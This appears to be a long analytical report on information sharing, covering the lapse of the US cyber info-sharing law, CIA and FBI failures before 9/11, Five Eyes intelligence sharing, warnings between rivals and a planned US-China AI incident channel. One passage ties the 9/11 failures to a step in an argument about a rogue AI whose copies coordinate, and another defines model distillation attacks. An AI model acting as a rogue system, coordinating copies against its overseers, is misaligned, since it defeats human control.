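The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it on 12 November in the law that reopened the federal government, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again until 3 February, when President Trump signed a spending law that extended it to 30 September 2026. A stopgap bill in September moved the date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On 8 December, House lawmakers proposed another extension in a bill to fund the government until 19 March, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

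The February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had shared during the gap therefore got their protection back, but they couldn't have counted on that when deciding whether to share. A cautious lawyer would have advised waiting, though a company that expected Congress to act might have kept sharing.

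No published count compares how much companies shared before, during and after the lapses, so the evidence consists of statements by people in the field. In *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), the think tank CNAS reports that sharing slowed during the first lapse but did not collapse. Health-ISAC's chief security officer saw that companies were less willing to share with the federal government and that federal agencies were sending less information back. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said companies were involving lawyers more often before they shared.

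These accounts are plausible, but the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, which could alone have reduced what agencies sent out. Many of the people describing harm also wanted Congress to renew the Act. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. He wanted the Act renewed too, but said he hadn't seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. A count of reports from existing members would miss some of that loss.

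Daniel also said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in federal staff and funding. Those cuts make it even harder to isolate the effect of the law. The Congressional Research Service warns that private exchanges of threat information may collapse without the Act's explicit permission. The six-week gap is a poor test of that warning because many companies expected it to end, which gave established sharing groups good reason to wait it out.

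### The dispute in the Senate

Long-term renewal has support in both parties. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He says he will support renewal if Congress also adopts his amendment to "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech" by pressuring social media companies. Paul objects to CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed free speech and said it had ended.

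Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials. Little in the Act supports Paul's complaint. It covers technical information about attacks, and the U.S. Code lets federal agencies use that information only for listed purposes, such as countering cyberattacks, serious threats to people and certain crimes. The list does not include moderating political speech. Paul's position makes more sense as a bargaining tactic, in which he withholds something most senators want until they accept a separate limit on officials.

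The Trump administration shares his complaint about CISA's past work, but its senior cybersecurity officials and businesses have asked for a straightforward extension. On 1 November 2026, 35 industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, urged Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed", so defenders need the legal certainty to share information quickly (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The renewal is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate version.

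The dispute is a failure to agree, though few of those involved oppose the Act itself. Renewal needs a bill to pass both chambers, so one committee chairman can delay everyone else. Paul is due to give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027. His expected successor, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

Supporters of renewal disagree about how long it should last. Congress included an expiry date to force itself to review the Act's effects on liability and civil liberties. CNAS argues that the deadline has produced repeated lapses without reform, and recommends making the Act permanent or greatly extending it. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that would give Congress time to add AI threats. He thinks the existing definitions could cover many of these threats, but would like the law to name distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers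 to train another model to copy its abilities.

### Federal money for the Multi-State ISAC

Legal protection is of limited use to a government that can't afford to take part. The Multi-State ISAC, run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves state and local governments, many of which have few or no security specialists. The Center's agreement with CISA ended on 30 September 2025, the day the Act first expired, according to Particle.news' *Cyber Information-Sharing Law Expires as Federal Backing for MS‑ISAC Ends*.

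Towns and counties seldom compete for customers, so they have less reason than banks to hide an attack from their peers. Their problem is closer to Varian's weakest-link case, in which better-off defenders benefit from helping to pay for the protection of a defender that finds it expensive. Federal funding provided this help through taxes. If the centre has to replace that funding with membership fees, the places with the smallest budgets are the most likely to leave, and they may be the ones that most need outside warnings.

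There is little public evidence of what members did next. The number that stayed would show only part of the effect, because a few large states could keep paying while hundreds of small towns dropped out. It would be more useful to know which members left, whether they found another source of warnings, and how long they then took to discover an intrusion.

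## Secrecy between agencies before the September 11 attacks

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the FBI failed to pool what they knew about two of the al-Qaeda hijackers. Most of the reasons companies have for hiding threat reports don't apply to these agencies, which don't compete for customers or sue each other, and which both answer to the US president. For intelligence agencies, the biggest drawback of sharing information is usually the risk of losing secrets, and the US government has elaborate rules to protect them.

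### What classification protects

The government classifies information at three levels, according to how much its release could damage national security. Releasing confidential information could cause damage, releasing secret information serious damage, and releasing top secret information "exceptionally grave damage".

According to The IT Law Wiki, a person generally has to meet three conditions to read classified information. An agency must find them eligible, normally by checking their background and granting a security clearance. They must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they must need the information for their work, which is the need-to-know rule. Some material is also held in compartments, each covering a particular source or method, such as intercepts from one foreign network. Even someone with a top secret clearance needs separate approval to read material in a compartment.

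Clearances keep out people likely to betray secrets, and need-to-know rules limit how much a traitor can take if one gets through. Compartments further protect sources. If only four people heard a conversation, they can infer from a leaked report of it that one of them is an informer or that someone is listening. They can then find the informer or change their phones, and the agency gets no more reports from that source. A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that reckless declassification could ruin methods of breaking into computers, damage relations with foreign governments and get people killed. Those governments often share secrets only under originator control, which lets them decide who else may see what they supply.

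Classification cost the government $8.8 billion in the 2009 financial year, not counting the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. That figure also leaves out the harm done when classification kept information from officials.

### The trail of two hijackers

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that several suspected terrorists were planning to meet in Kuala Lumpur. The agency had only first names, including "Khalid" and "Nawaf". *From Threat to Threat*, a chapter of the official 2004 report on the attacks, describes how the CIA identified Khalid al-Mihdhar and tracked him to Malaysia, where he arrived on 5 January 2000. The CIA also learned that he had a US visa. On 8 January he flew to Bangkok with two companions. CIA officers there learned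 of the flight too late to follow them, and a week later Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi flew to Los Angeles.

The NSA could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database. It considered such research a job for the agencies it served and waited for them to ask, but received no request, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004). With the full name, the State Department would quickly have found that Hazmi also had a US visa, issued in the same city as Mihdhar's and on almost the same day.

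In March 2000, officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA didn't pass this to the FBI, and it didn't ask the State Department to put either man on its terrorist watchlist, which visa and border officials used. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), 50 to 60 people, including managers, analysts and officers on loan from the NSA and FBI, read at least one of six cables about the men's travel.

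One of the FBI officers on loan had drafted a message to the FBI on 5 January. Nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The same day, a CIA officer told colleagues by cable that the FBI already had the information. The inspector general couldn't establish whether anyone had passed the information on, and found no sign that anyone had checked.

Many readers could assume that someone else was responsible for raising the alarm. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) found that CIA employees thought at least one of the FBI officers was there to make sure such reports reached the FBI, but the officers themselves didn't think so. Because of such assumptions, the readers' decisions weren't independent. If they had been, and 55 readers had each had a 5% chance of raising the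 alarm, there would have been a 94% chance that at least one did.

Most of these readers worked for one agency, opposed al-Qaeda and had seen the same cables, yet the warning was not sent. This is a problem for step 4 of the argument about a rogue AI, which assumes that shared aims and knowledge remove most delay. Copies of an AI model could make the same mistake if each assumed that another had sent the warning.

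The FBI also missed a chance to identify the two men. In 2000 they rented rooms in San Diego from one of its informants. He mentioned his new lodgers to the agent who handled him, but the agent learned only their first names.

The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes more chances in 2001. In January, an informant shared by the CIA and FBI identified a man in a photograph from the Kuala Lumpur meeting as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the US warship *Cole* three months earlier. The CIA didn't tell the FBI agents investigating the bombing. On 11 June, a CIA analyst met some of those agents, and an FBI colleague showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight but volunteered nothing. He later said he wasn't authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information.

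Mihdhar had left the United States in June 2000. He got a new visa two days after the meeting and returned on 4 July. That summer, a CIA official asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to go through the Kuala Lumpur files in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately saw its significance. Three days later, both men were on the watchlist.

By then they were already in the country, and the watchlist couldn't stop them from boarding a domestic flight. The State Department's list had about 60,000 names, but the list the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave airlines had only 12, according to the 9/11 Commission. The FAA's longtime head of aviation security said he hadn't heard of the larger list until 2004.

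### The wall between intelligence and criminal cases

On 28 August, an analyst at FBI headquarters asked the New York office to find Mihdhar. She marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days, and the office assigned the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. One of the *Cole* investigators wanted to help, but the analyst told him he couldn't because he worked on criminal cases, which a "wall" separated from intelligence. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die".

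The wall between FBI intelligence agents and prosecutors grew out of a 1978 law on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Courts interpreted the law as allowing such surveillance only when its main purpose was to gather intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. In 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that required the FBI to share intelligence with prosecutors but regulated how it did so.

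Officials then applied the procedures much more strictly than Reno had written them. The Justice Department office that presented FBI warrant requests to the surveillance court took sole control over passing intelligence to prosecutors, and threatened to stop presenting the requests if it lost that control. The FBI's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper". Agents came to believe that they couldn't give criminal investigators any intelligence, even from the CIA or NSA. The NSA began to require permission before anyone passed its reports on bin Laden to criminal investigators.

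The *Cole* investigator could have joined the search, because his existing case covered it and the NSA had approved the release of its information. But the rule was unclear and FBI staff could be penalized for sharing too much, so they treated it as a ban, much as the bank's lawyers did when considering a threat report.

When Attorney General John Ashcroft testified in 2004 about the failures before the attacks, he blamed the 1995 procedures known as "the wall". A staff study for the inquiry rejected this as an oversimplification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The procedures explain the events of January 2000 especially poorly, because the CIA had an approved channel for informing the FBI but left the message in draft.

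### Clues in Phoenix and Minneapolis

In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters in a memo that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended contacting the schools and checking the visas of foreign applicants. Managers named as recipients didn't see the memo until after the attacks, partly because the FBI's computer system didn't notify people when a document was addressed to them.

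In August 2001, the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. Agents wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought they had too little evidence linking him to a foreign power to get an intelligence warrant. Ahmed Ressam, who had been caught with explosives on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport, was by then co-operating with investigators. He recognised Moussaoui from training camps in Afghanistan, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. The 9/11 Commission concluded that Ressam's identification of him would have been enough to get the warrant.

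| Information | Who had it before the attacks | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight | CIA, from early 2000 | FBI's acting director |
| Phoenix memo | FBI agents in Phoenix and a few others | Managers named on the memo, FAA headquarters |
| Moussaoui's arrest | FBI in Minneapolis, CIA director | FBI's acting director |
| Moussaoui's time in the camps | Ressam | FBI in Minneapolis |
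| Surge in threat reports | President and senior officials | Most FBI field agents |

Information sometimes moved between agencies faster than it moved within them. On 23 August, CIA director George Tenet received a briefing on Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The FBI's acting director didn't hear about the case until 11 September.

### Whether pooling would have stopped the attacks

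Hindsight may make the clues, when set out in a table, look easier to combine than they were. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor, wrote that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals" because each signal has several plausible meanings beforehand. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator in 2001, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one of tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings.

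Suppose agencies pool 10,000 leads, of which ten concern real plots. If reviewers flag 90% of the real leads and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will flag nine real leads and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged leads will be real. Pooling helps much more when it joins two leads about the same person, as would have happened if someone had shown Ressam a picture of Moussaoui in August.

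Wohlstetter's argument doesn't excuse every failure. In December 1999, less than a month before the Kuala Lumpur meeting, the CIA reminded all its field offices to put suspected terrorists on the watchlist. Officers could have followed that instruction without foreseeing the attacks. The analyst who found the cable about Hazmi also grasped its importance three weeks before the attacks.

Even so, the 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting the two men would have been enough. Neither was a pilot, and al-Qaeda adapted when other recruits failed to enter the country. The Commission saw more promise in arresting them in August 2001, which might have derailed the plot. The FBI could have held them then for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. Although they were using their real names, finding them in time would have taken luck as well as skill. The CIA's inspector general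 found no "silver bullet" that would have prevented the attacks, and the Justice Department's inspector general declined to guess whether they could have been prevented.

The agencies had shared far more during the alert before the millennium celebrations. FBI officials briefed cabinet members in person, and warnings reached local police and airport managers. The alert seems to have had nothing to do with the best-known success of that period, Ressam's arrest on 14 December 1999. A customs inspector noticed that he was nervous and sent him for a further check, and she credited her training and experience for that decision. After the alert, the FBI went back to sharing very little.

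### Wider access and its price

The 9/11 Commission objected that the need-to-know rule assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also found that officials risked punishment for sharing information but not for withholding it. It proposed that agencies first write each report in a form that as many people as possible could read, and keep details of the source separate. Analysts could then search across agencies and ask for more details, and the system would record who had looked at what.

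Congress loosened the legal rules behind the wall in 2001. In 2004 it created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and ordered the government to build a system for sharing information about terrorism. A near miss in 2009 showed the limits of these reforms. A Nigerian banker warned the US embassy that his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had come under the influence of extremists. The warning reached the new National Counterterrorism Center, but Abdulmutallab still boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb, which failed to explode properly. A White House review concluded that analysts had access to the relevant information but hadn't connected it.

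Wider access also let one person take far more. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables. She could read cables from all over the world because the department had made them available on a military network as part of the push for more sharing. After the leak, the department cut off that access for legitimate users as well.

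Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group before his arrest in 2023. His case is weaker evidence against sharing between agencies, because he had broad access partly to maintain computer systems. Colleagues had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of them didn't tell security officials everything they knew, so a failure to share information helped the leak continue.

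An agency that restricts a report may exclude the person who would have understood it, but circulating it widely may expose the secret. In the terms used earlier, understanding a report is close to a best-shot problem, because one perceptive reader may be enough. Keeping it secret is a weakest-link problem, because any reader could leak it.

Suppose each reader independently has a 2% chance of seeing why a report matters and a 0.01% chance of leaking it. With 200 readers, there is a 98% chance that someone understands it and a 2% chance that someone leaks it. With 10,000 readers, someone is almost certain to understand it, but the chance of a leak is 63%. On these figures, 200 readers would be much better than 10,000. But choosing the right 200 is difficult, and the cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi show that even several dozen readers may not help if nobody knows whose job it is to act.

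Agencies can share a report more easily if they remove its source, because a leak then does less harm. Classifying less also makes sharing easier. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, Lauren Harper argues that agencies still classify far too much and that the declassification system is broken. AI might speed up declassification, but officials would still have to decide which secrets matter.

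### Passing secrets to private companies

Companies run much of the infrastructure that attackers target, but few of their employees have security clearances. The government can clear some of them, but a cleared manager may still be unable to pass a warning to the engineers who would have to act on it, and the company may have nowhere secure to store it. Even the FBI had trouble handling classified information before the 2001 attacks, when a squad of as many as 25 people in its New York office shared one secure telephone.

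Agencies can instead write a version of a report that leaves out the source, but someone has to take the time to do it. At a White House meeting on 5 July 2001, the CIA briefed domestic agencies on the al-Qaeda threat and, according to those present, told them not to pass the information on. An immigration official asked for a summary she could send to field offices but never received one.

A company that receives such a version may find it hard to judge. "Block this address" is easy to follow if the address belongs to an obscure server, but a company may want to see the evidence before it cuts off a supplier. Delay makes the problem worse. If an attacker keeps each server for ten days on average and is equally likely to abandon it on any day, a warning has about a 90% chance of still being useful after one day, 37% after ten days, and 5% after thirty.

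Delays can also start with companies. In December 2011, hackers began a co-ordinated campaign against natural gas pipeline companies. According to *Barriers to Cyber Information Sharing* (Harwood, 2014), DHS didn't recognise the campaign until March 2012 because it hadn't received timely reports of the incidents. DHS was then developing Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a programme that gave classified indicators to internet security providers with clearances. The providers used the indicators to protect customers, who never saw them. Customers therefore didn't need clearances, but they had to trust a filter they couldn't inspect.

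The 2015 Act required agencies to set up procedures for sharing classified indicators with people at companies who hold security clearances, and for declassifying other indicators. Agencies can still decide not to share, and reviews of the Act's programmes found that some do. A company that hears nothing cannot tell whether the government is withholding information or has nothing to report.

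## Intelligence sharing among allies and between rivals

The CIA and the FBI answered to the same president, who could order them to cooperate. Sovereign states have no common authority above them, yet some exchange secrets every day, and hostile governments have warned each other about terrorist plots.

### How the Five Eyes work

The closest arrangement is the Five Eyes, in which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence. It grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. In 1943, British and US Army codebreakers divided the work. The Americans took main responsibility for Japanese army and air force codes, and the British for German and Italian ones. In March 1946 the two countries signed the agreement now known as UKUSA. The agreement is still the foundation of their cooperation in signals intelligence, which means intercepting and studying foreign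 communications, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time*.

Under the UKUSA agreement, a party that wanted to withhold something had to ask the other to agree. The exchange was otherwise to be "unrestricted", and it covered intercepted messages, codebreaking, translations and knowledge of foreign equipment. Within a single government, by contrast, the person who wants secret information usually has to show a need for it.

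Geography makes the partners useful to each other. A listening station in Australia can pick up signals that never reach one in England. Australia's signals agency concentrates on South and East Asia, while by most accounts Britain covers much of Europe and the Middle East, and New Zealand covers the South Pacific. The governments have never published the full division of work.

The 1946 agreement also required both countries to handle the material under identical security regulations. Common standards matter because shared secrets are only as safe as the least secure country that holds them. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer in Halifax, sold secrets to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in 2012. He had access to a network that all five countries used, so he could betray the other four countries' secrets as well as Canada's.

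### Originator control

Suppose a British analyst wants to send France a report that relies on an American intercept. Under originator control, Britain has to ask the United States, which can agree, refuse, or supply a version that hides the source. The UKUSA agreement included such a rule from the start, barring either country from giving the intelligence to a third without the other's approval.

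The rule makes sharing safer for the supplier, who doesn't have to trust the recipient's judgment about who else should see the information, but it also slows warnings down. A report might draw on four foreign suppliers that each take two days on average to answer. If the waits are independent and exponentially distributed, the last answer arrives after about four days on average. If each supplier independently agrees 90% of the time, all four agree only 66% of the time.

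Recipients sometimes break the rule against passing on intelligence without the supplier's consent. In May 2017 President Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot to hide bombs in laptops. The intelligence reportedly came from Israel, which had not agreed to share it with Russia. Trump said he had the right to share facts about terrorism and airline safety. A US president can legally declassify almost anything, so Israel's only real protection was the threat to share less in future.

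Courts can also force a government to disclose intelligence it promised an ally to keep secret. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the foreign secretary to publish a summary of US intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. A US court had already made similar findings public, but British ministers feared that Washington would share less intelligence. Parliament restricted such disclosures in 2013 to protect the exchange, which made it harder for people to use the courts to uncover evidence of their own mistreatment.

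Even Five Eyes members keep some intelligence from one another. US agencies mark some reports NOFORN, which bars foreign nationals from reading them, so a British officer working inside a US agency may be unable to read a colleague's reports. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) recommends lifting that restriction for Five Eyes representatives who work inside US agencies.

### Walsh's theory of why states share

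The political scientist James Igoe Walsh, in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, explains these arrangements as a trade-off between the gains from sharing and the fear that a partner will defect, or break the agreement. The gains grow when partners specialise. If one state photographs a target's missile bases by satellite and the other recruits agents in its government, both learn more than if each had tried to do both jobs. But specialising also makes defection more damaging. If the first state points its satellites elsewhere, its partner may have no other way to count the missiles.

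Senders can defect by withholding intelligence, exaggerating its quality or making it up. Recipients can deliberately pass it to someone else, or a spy in their ranks can. These betrayals are hard to detect because intelligence agencies hide their sources even from allies. They are also hard to punish by damaging the partner's reputation, because a public accusation would reveal what the two states were sharing.

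Walsh's answer is a hierarchy in which a dominant state makes the main decisions and checks on its partners, and in return offers them intelligence, money or protection. It may supervise a partner's operations, train and vet the partner's staff, or demand raw data to verify the partner's conclusions. Monitoring costs the dominant state money and limits its partners' freedom, so Walsh expects hierarchy only where the gains from sharing and the damage from defection are both large.

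Suppose a state gains 10 from sharing intelligence, loses 50 if its partner defects, and pays 3 to monitor the partner. Without monitoring, the expected value of sharing is 10 − 50p, where p is the chance of defection, so the state should share only if p is below 20%.

| Partner | Chance of defection | Value without monitoring | Value with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted ally | 10%, or 5% if monitored | 5 | 4.5 |
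| Doubtful partner | 40%, or 10% if monitored | −10 | 2 |
| Rival that refuses monitoring | 40% | −10 | Not available |

It is worth sharing with a doubtful partner only if that partner is monitored, but a trusted ally isn't worth monitoring. If specialising raises the gain to 15 and the possible loss to 100, the highest risk worth taking without monitoring falls from 20% to 15%. Closer partners can therefore have more reason to monitor each other.

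Walsh tests the theory on US relations with Britain and West Germany in the early Cold War. Historians usually describe the partnership with Britain as open and fairly equal, so it is an unlikely place to find hierarchy. Walsh argues that direct and indirect US control helped keep the partnership open. The United States had more reason to fear betrayal by the new West German service, and took a direct part in managing it. The comparison supports the theory, though Walsh concentrates on American decisions because most available records are American.

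Monitoring did little against spies. A dominant state can punish a government for breaking an agreement, but the British and West German governments were trying to keep theirs while Soviet agents worked in their intelligence services. Kim Philby represented British foreign intelligence in Washington from 1949 to 1951 while working for the Soviet Union. Heinz Felfe, who ran West German operations against Soviet intelligence, was a Soviet agent until his arrest in 1961.

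The theory also doesn't explain why these five countries became the inner group. Germany and Japan had far more to offer after the war than New Zealand did. Hager Ben Jaffel and Srdjan Vucetic, in *Beyond Five Eyes Intelligence* (2026), emphasise social relations, including ties left by empire. This explanation is partly compatible with the theory, since shared language and long acquaintance could have lowered the fear of defection.

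### When the United States stopped sharing

In February 1985 New Zealand refused to let the US destroyer *Buchanan* visit, because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States sharply reduced the intelligence it supplied to New Zealand, and in 1986 suspended its defence obligations to the country under the ANZUS treaty. Australia, Britain and Canada could still send New Zealand their own reports, but originator control meant they needed US permission to pass on American ones.

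The cut was never complete. New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes, and in 1989 its signals agency opened a new station to intercept satellite communications. David Lange, the prime minister who had imposed the ban, later complained that officials had told him and other ministers very little about how closely the agencies worked together. According to a leaked US diplomatic cable, full access was restored in 2009. New Zealand had lost some access for more than two decades over a disagreement about ships, although it had leaked nothing.

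Ukraine was not a Five Eyes member, but after Russia's invasion in 2022 it relied on US intelligence to choose targets and detect incoming missiles. On 5 March 2025, five days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued on camera at the White House, the CIA's director confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The United States also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images bought by the US government. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause to hitting a mule with a plank to get its attention. The United States resumed sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

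Russian forces recaptured the town of Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region, within days of the pause. Some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the loss of intelligence. The pause probably made their position worse, but Russia had been attacking their supply road for weeks, so nobody can say how much difference it made.

Walsh treats the threat to end benefits as a way of enforcing a sharing agreement. In both cases, Washington used the threat to get its way on another issue. Allies that expect this have a reason to keep some duplicate capacity, even though it wastes money while relations are good. The dominant state can also be careless with secrets. After WikiLeaks published US documents in 2010, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, Webb's review of Walsh's later book in the CIA's journal, asked whether partners might now distrust the United States and share less.

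By 2026 allies were reassessing their dependence on US intelligence and moving toward greater autonomy, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026). They had also begun to worry about how Washington would use the intelligence they gave it. In November 2025, news reports said that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought US strikes on them were illegal. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false.

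The Five Eyes still act together in public. In June 2026 they issued a rare joint call for organisations to prepare for threats from advanced AI (Muncaster, 2026, *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*). Ministers from the five countries also gave AI its own section in their *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (Home Office, 2026). However, joint statements are a poor measure of trust, because members can make them without revealing their sources.

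### Warning an enemy

Rivals can't supervise each other's agencies, so Walsh's theory predicts little regular sharing between them. They do share when they have a common enemy and little to lose. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and China exchanged signals intelligence on the Soviet Union. Warning a rival about a terrorist plot is a smaller commitment. If the warning benefits the sender by 2 and misuse would harm it by 3, sending it to a government with a 40% chance of misusing it still has a positive expected value (2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.8).

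A 2015 directive also requires US intelligence agencies to warn intended victims when they have credible and specific information about a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The duty covers foreigners, and an agency can fulfil it by telling whoever is responsible for the victims' safety, including a hostile government. Officials can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger sources or a foreign partner that supplied the intelligence. Warning often serves American interests too, since Americans may be among the victims and the recipient may return the favour.

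In December 2017 the CIA told Russia about an Islamic State cell planning attacks in St Petersburg, including one on the Kazan Cathedral. Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested seven people before the planned date. President Putin phoned Trump to thank him, and the Kremlin said the information had been enough to find the suspects. Putin thanked Trump again in 2019 for a tip about attacks planned for the New Year holidays.

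The warning to Iran in January 2024 did not prevent an attack. Two suicide bombers killed about 90 people in Kerman at a ceremony for Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general killed by a US drone four years earlier. The Islamic State claimed responsibility. US officials later said they had privately given Iran a warning specific enough to be useful. Since this account comes from the sender, it is weak evidence about what Iran could have done. Some Iranian politicians had blamed the United States and Israel for the bombing, which suggests they might have distrusted a tip from Washington.

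On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow publicly told Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours because extremists had "imminent plans" to attack. US officials also warned Russia privately and, according to later press reports, named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. On 19 March Putin called Western warnings blackmail meant to frighten Russian society. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at the hall.

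Russia had paid some attention to the threat. On the day of the embassy's alert, the FSB announced that it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue, and officials may have thought this was the plot the US had warned about. The 48 hours covered by the alert had also passed without an attack. Russian intelligence chiefs later said the US information was too general to act on, which is hard to reconcile with reports that the warning named the hall.

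A government that distrusts a rival may give little weight to even a good warning from it. Suppose the government thinks there is a 2% chance of a major attack in a given week, and that the rival would send a warning 90% of the time if a plot were real. If it thinks the rival would send a false warning in 1% of quiet weeks, a warning raises its estimate of the chance of an attack to about 65%. If it suspects false warnings in 20% of quiet weeks, the estimate rises to only about 8%. That is still four times the original estimate and high enough to justify extra guards at concert halls, though the case for making arrests is weaker.

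Names and intercepted conversations can make a warning more convincing, but they may also expose the sender's source. Without such details, the recipient may be unable to confirm a real threat. In 2011 Russia warned the FBI that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived near Boston, had become an extremist. The FBI interviewed him, found no link to terrorism and asked Russia for more information, but received none. He and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013.

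These cases can't show how often warnings between rivals succeed, because the public usually hears about a warning only when a leader thanks the sender or people die. A government that quietly stops a plot may prefer not to admit who helped.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 and agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Economic officials then met in New York before President Xi's September visit to Washington and discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

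Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two leaders signed no formal AI agreement in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the written commitments, which are matching passages in separate statements. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, meet again by November and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, though neither passage defines an incident. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls it AI, but this is probably only a difference in wording.

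Other commitments are known from officials' statements. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

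| Commitment | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments' September statements |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September statements |
| Exchange methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, as an expectation |
| Adopt joint guardrails | Trump's remarks after Shenzhen |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen |

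Bessent described an agreement on military decisions, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes a broader phrase about keeping AI "always under human control".

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that in mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It also reports Bessent's view that each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. This is harder than passing on a tip about terrorists, because a government that reports its own AI accident may reveal how capable its models are and how poorly it controls them. The CIA revealed nothing embarrassing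 about the United States when it warned Russia about the Islamic State.

Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have used this as an argument for the talks, saying the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China may want to say little for the same reason. Neither country can inspect the other's laboratories to check for unreported incidents, so the channel lacks the monitoring that Walsh thinks makes sharing between wary partners possible.

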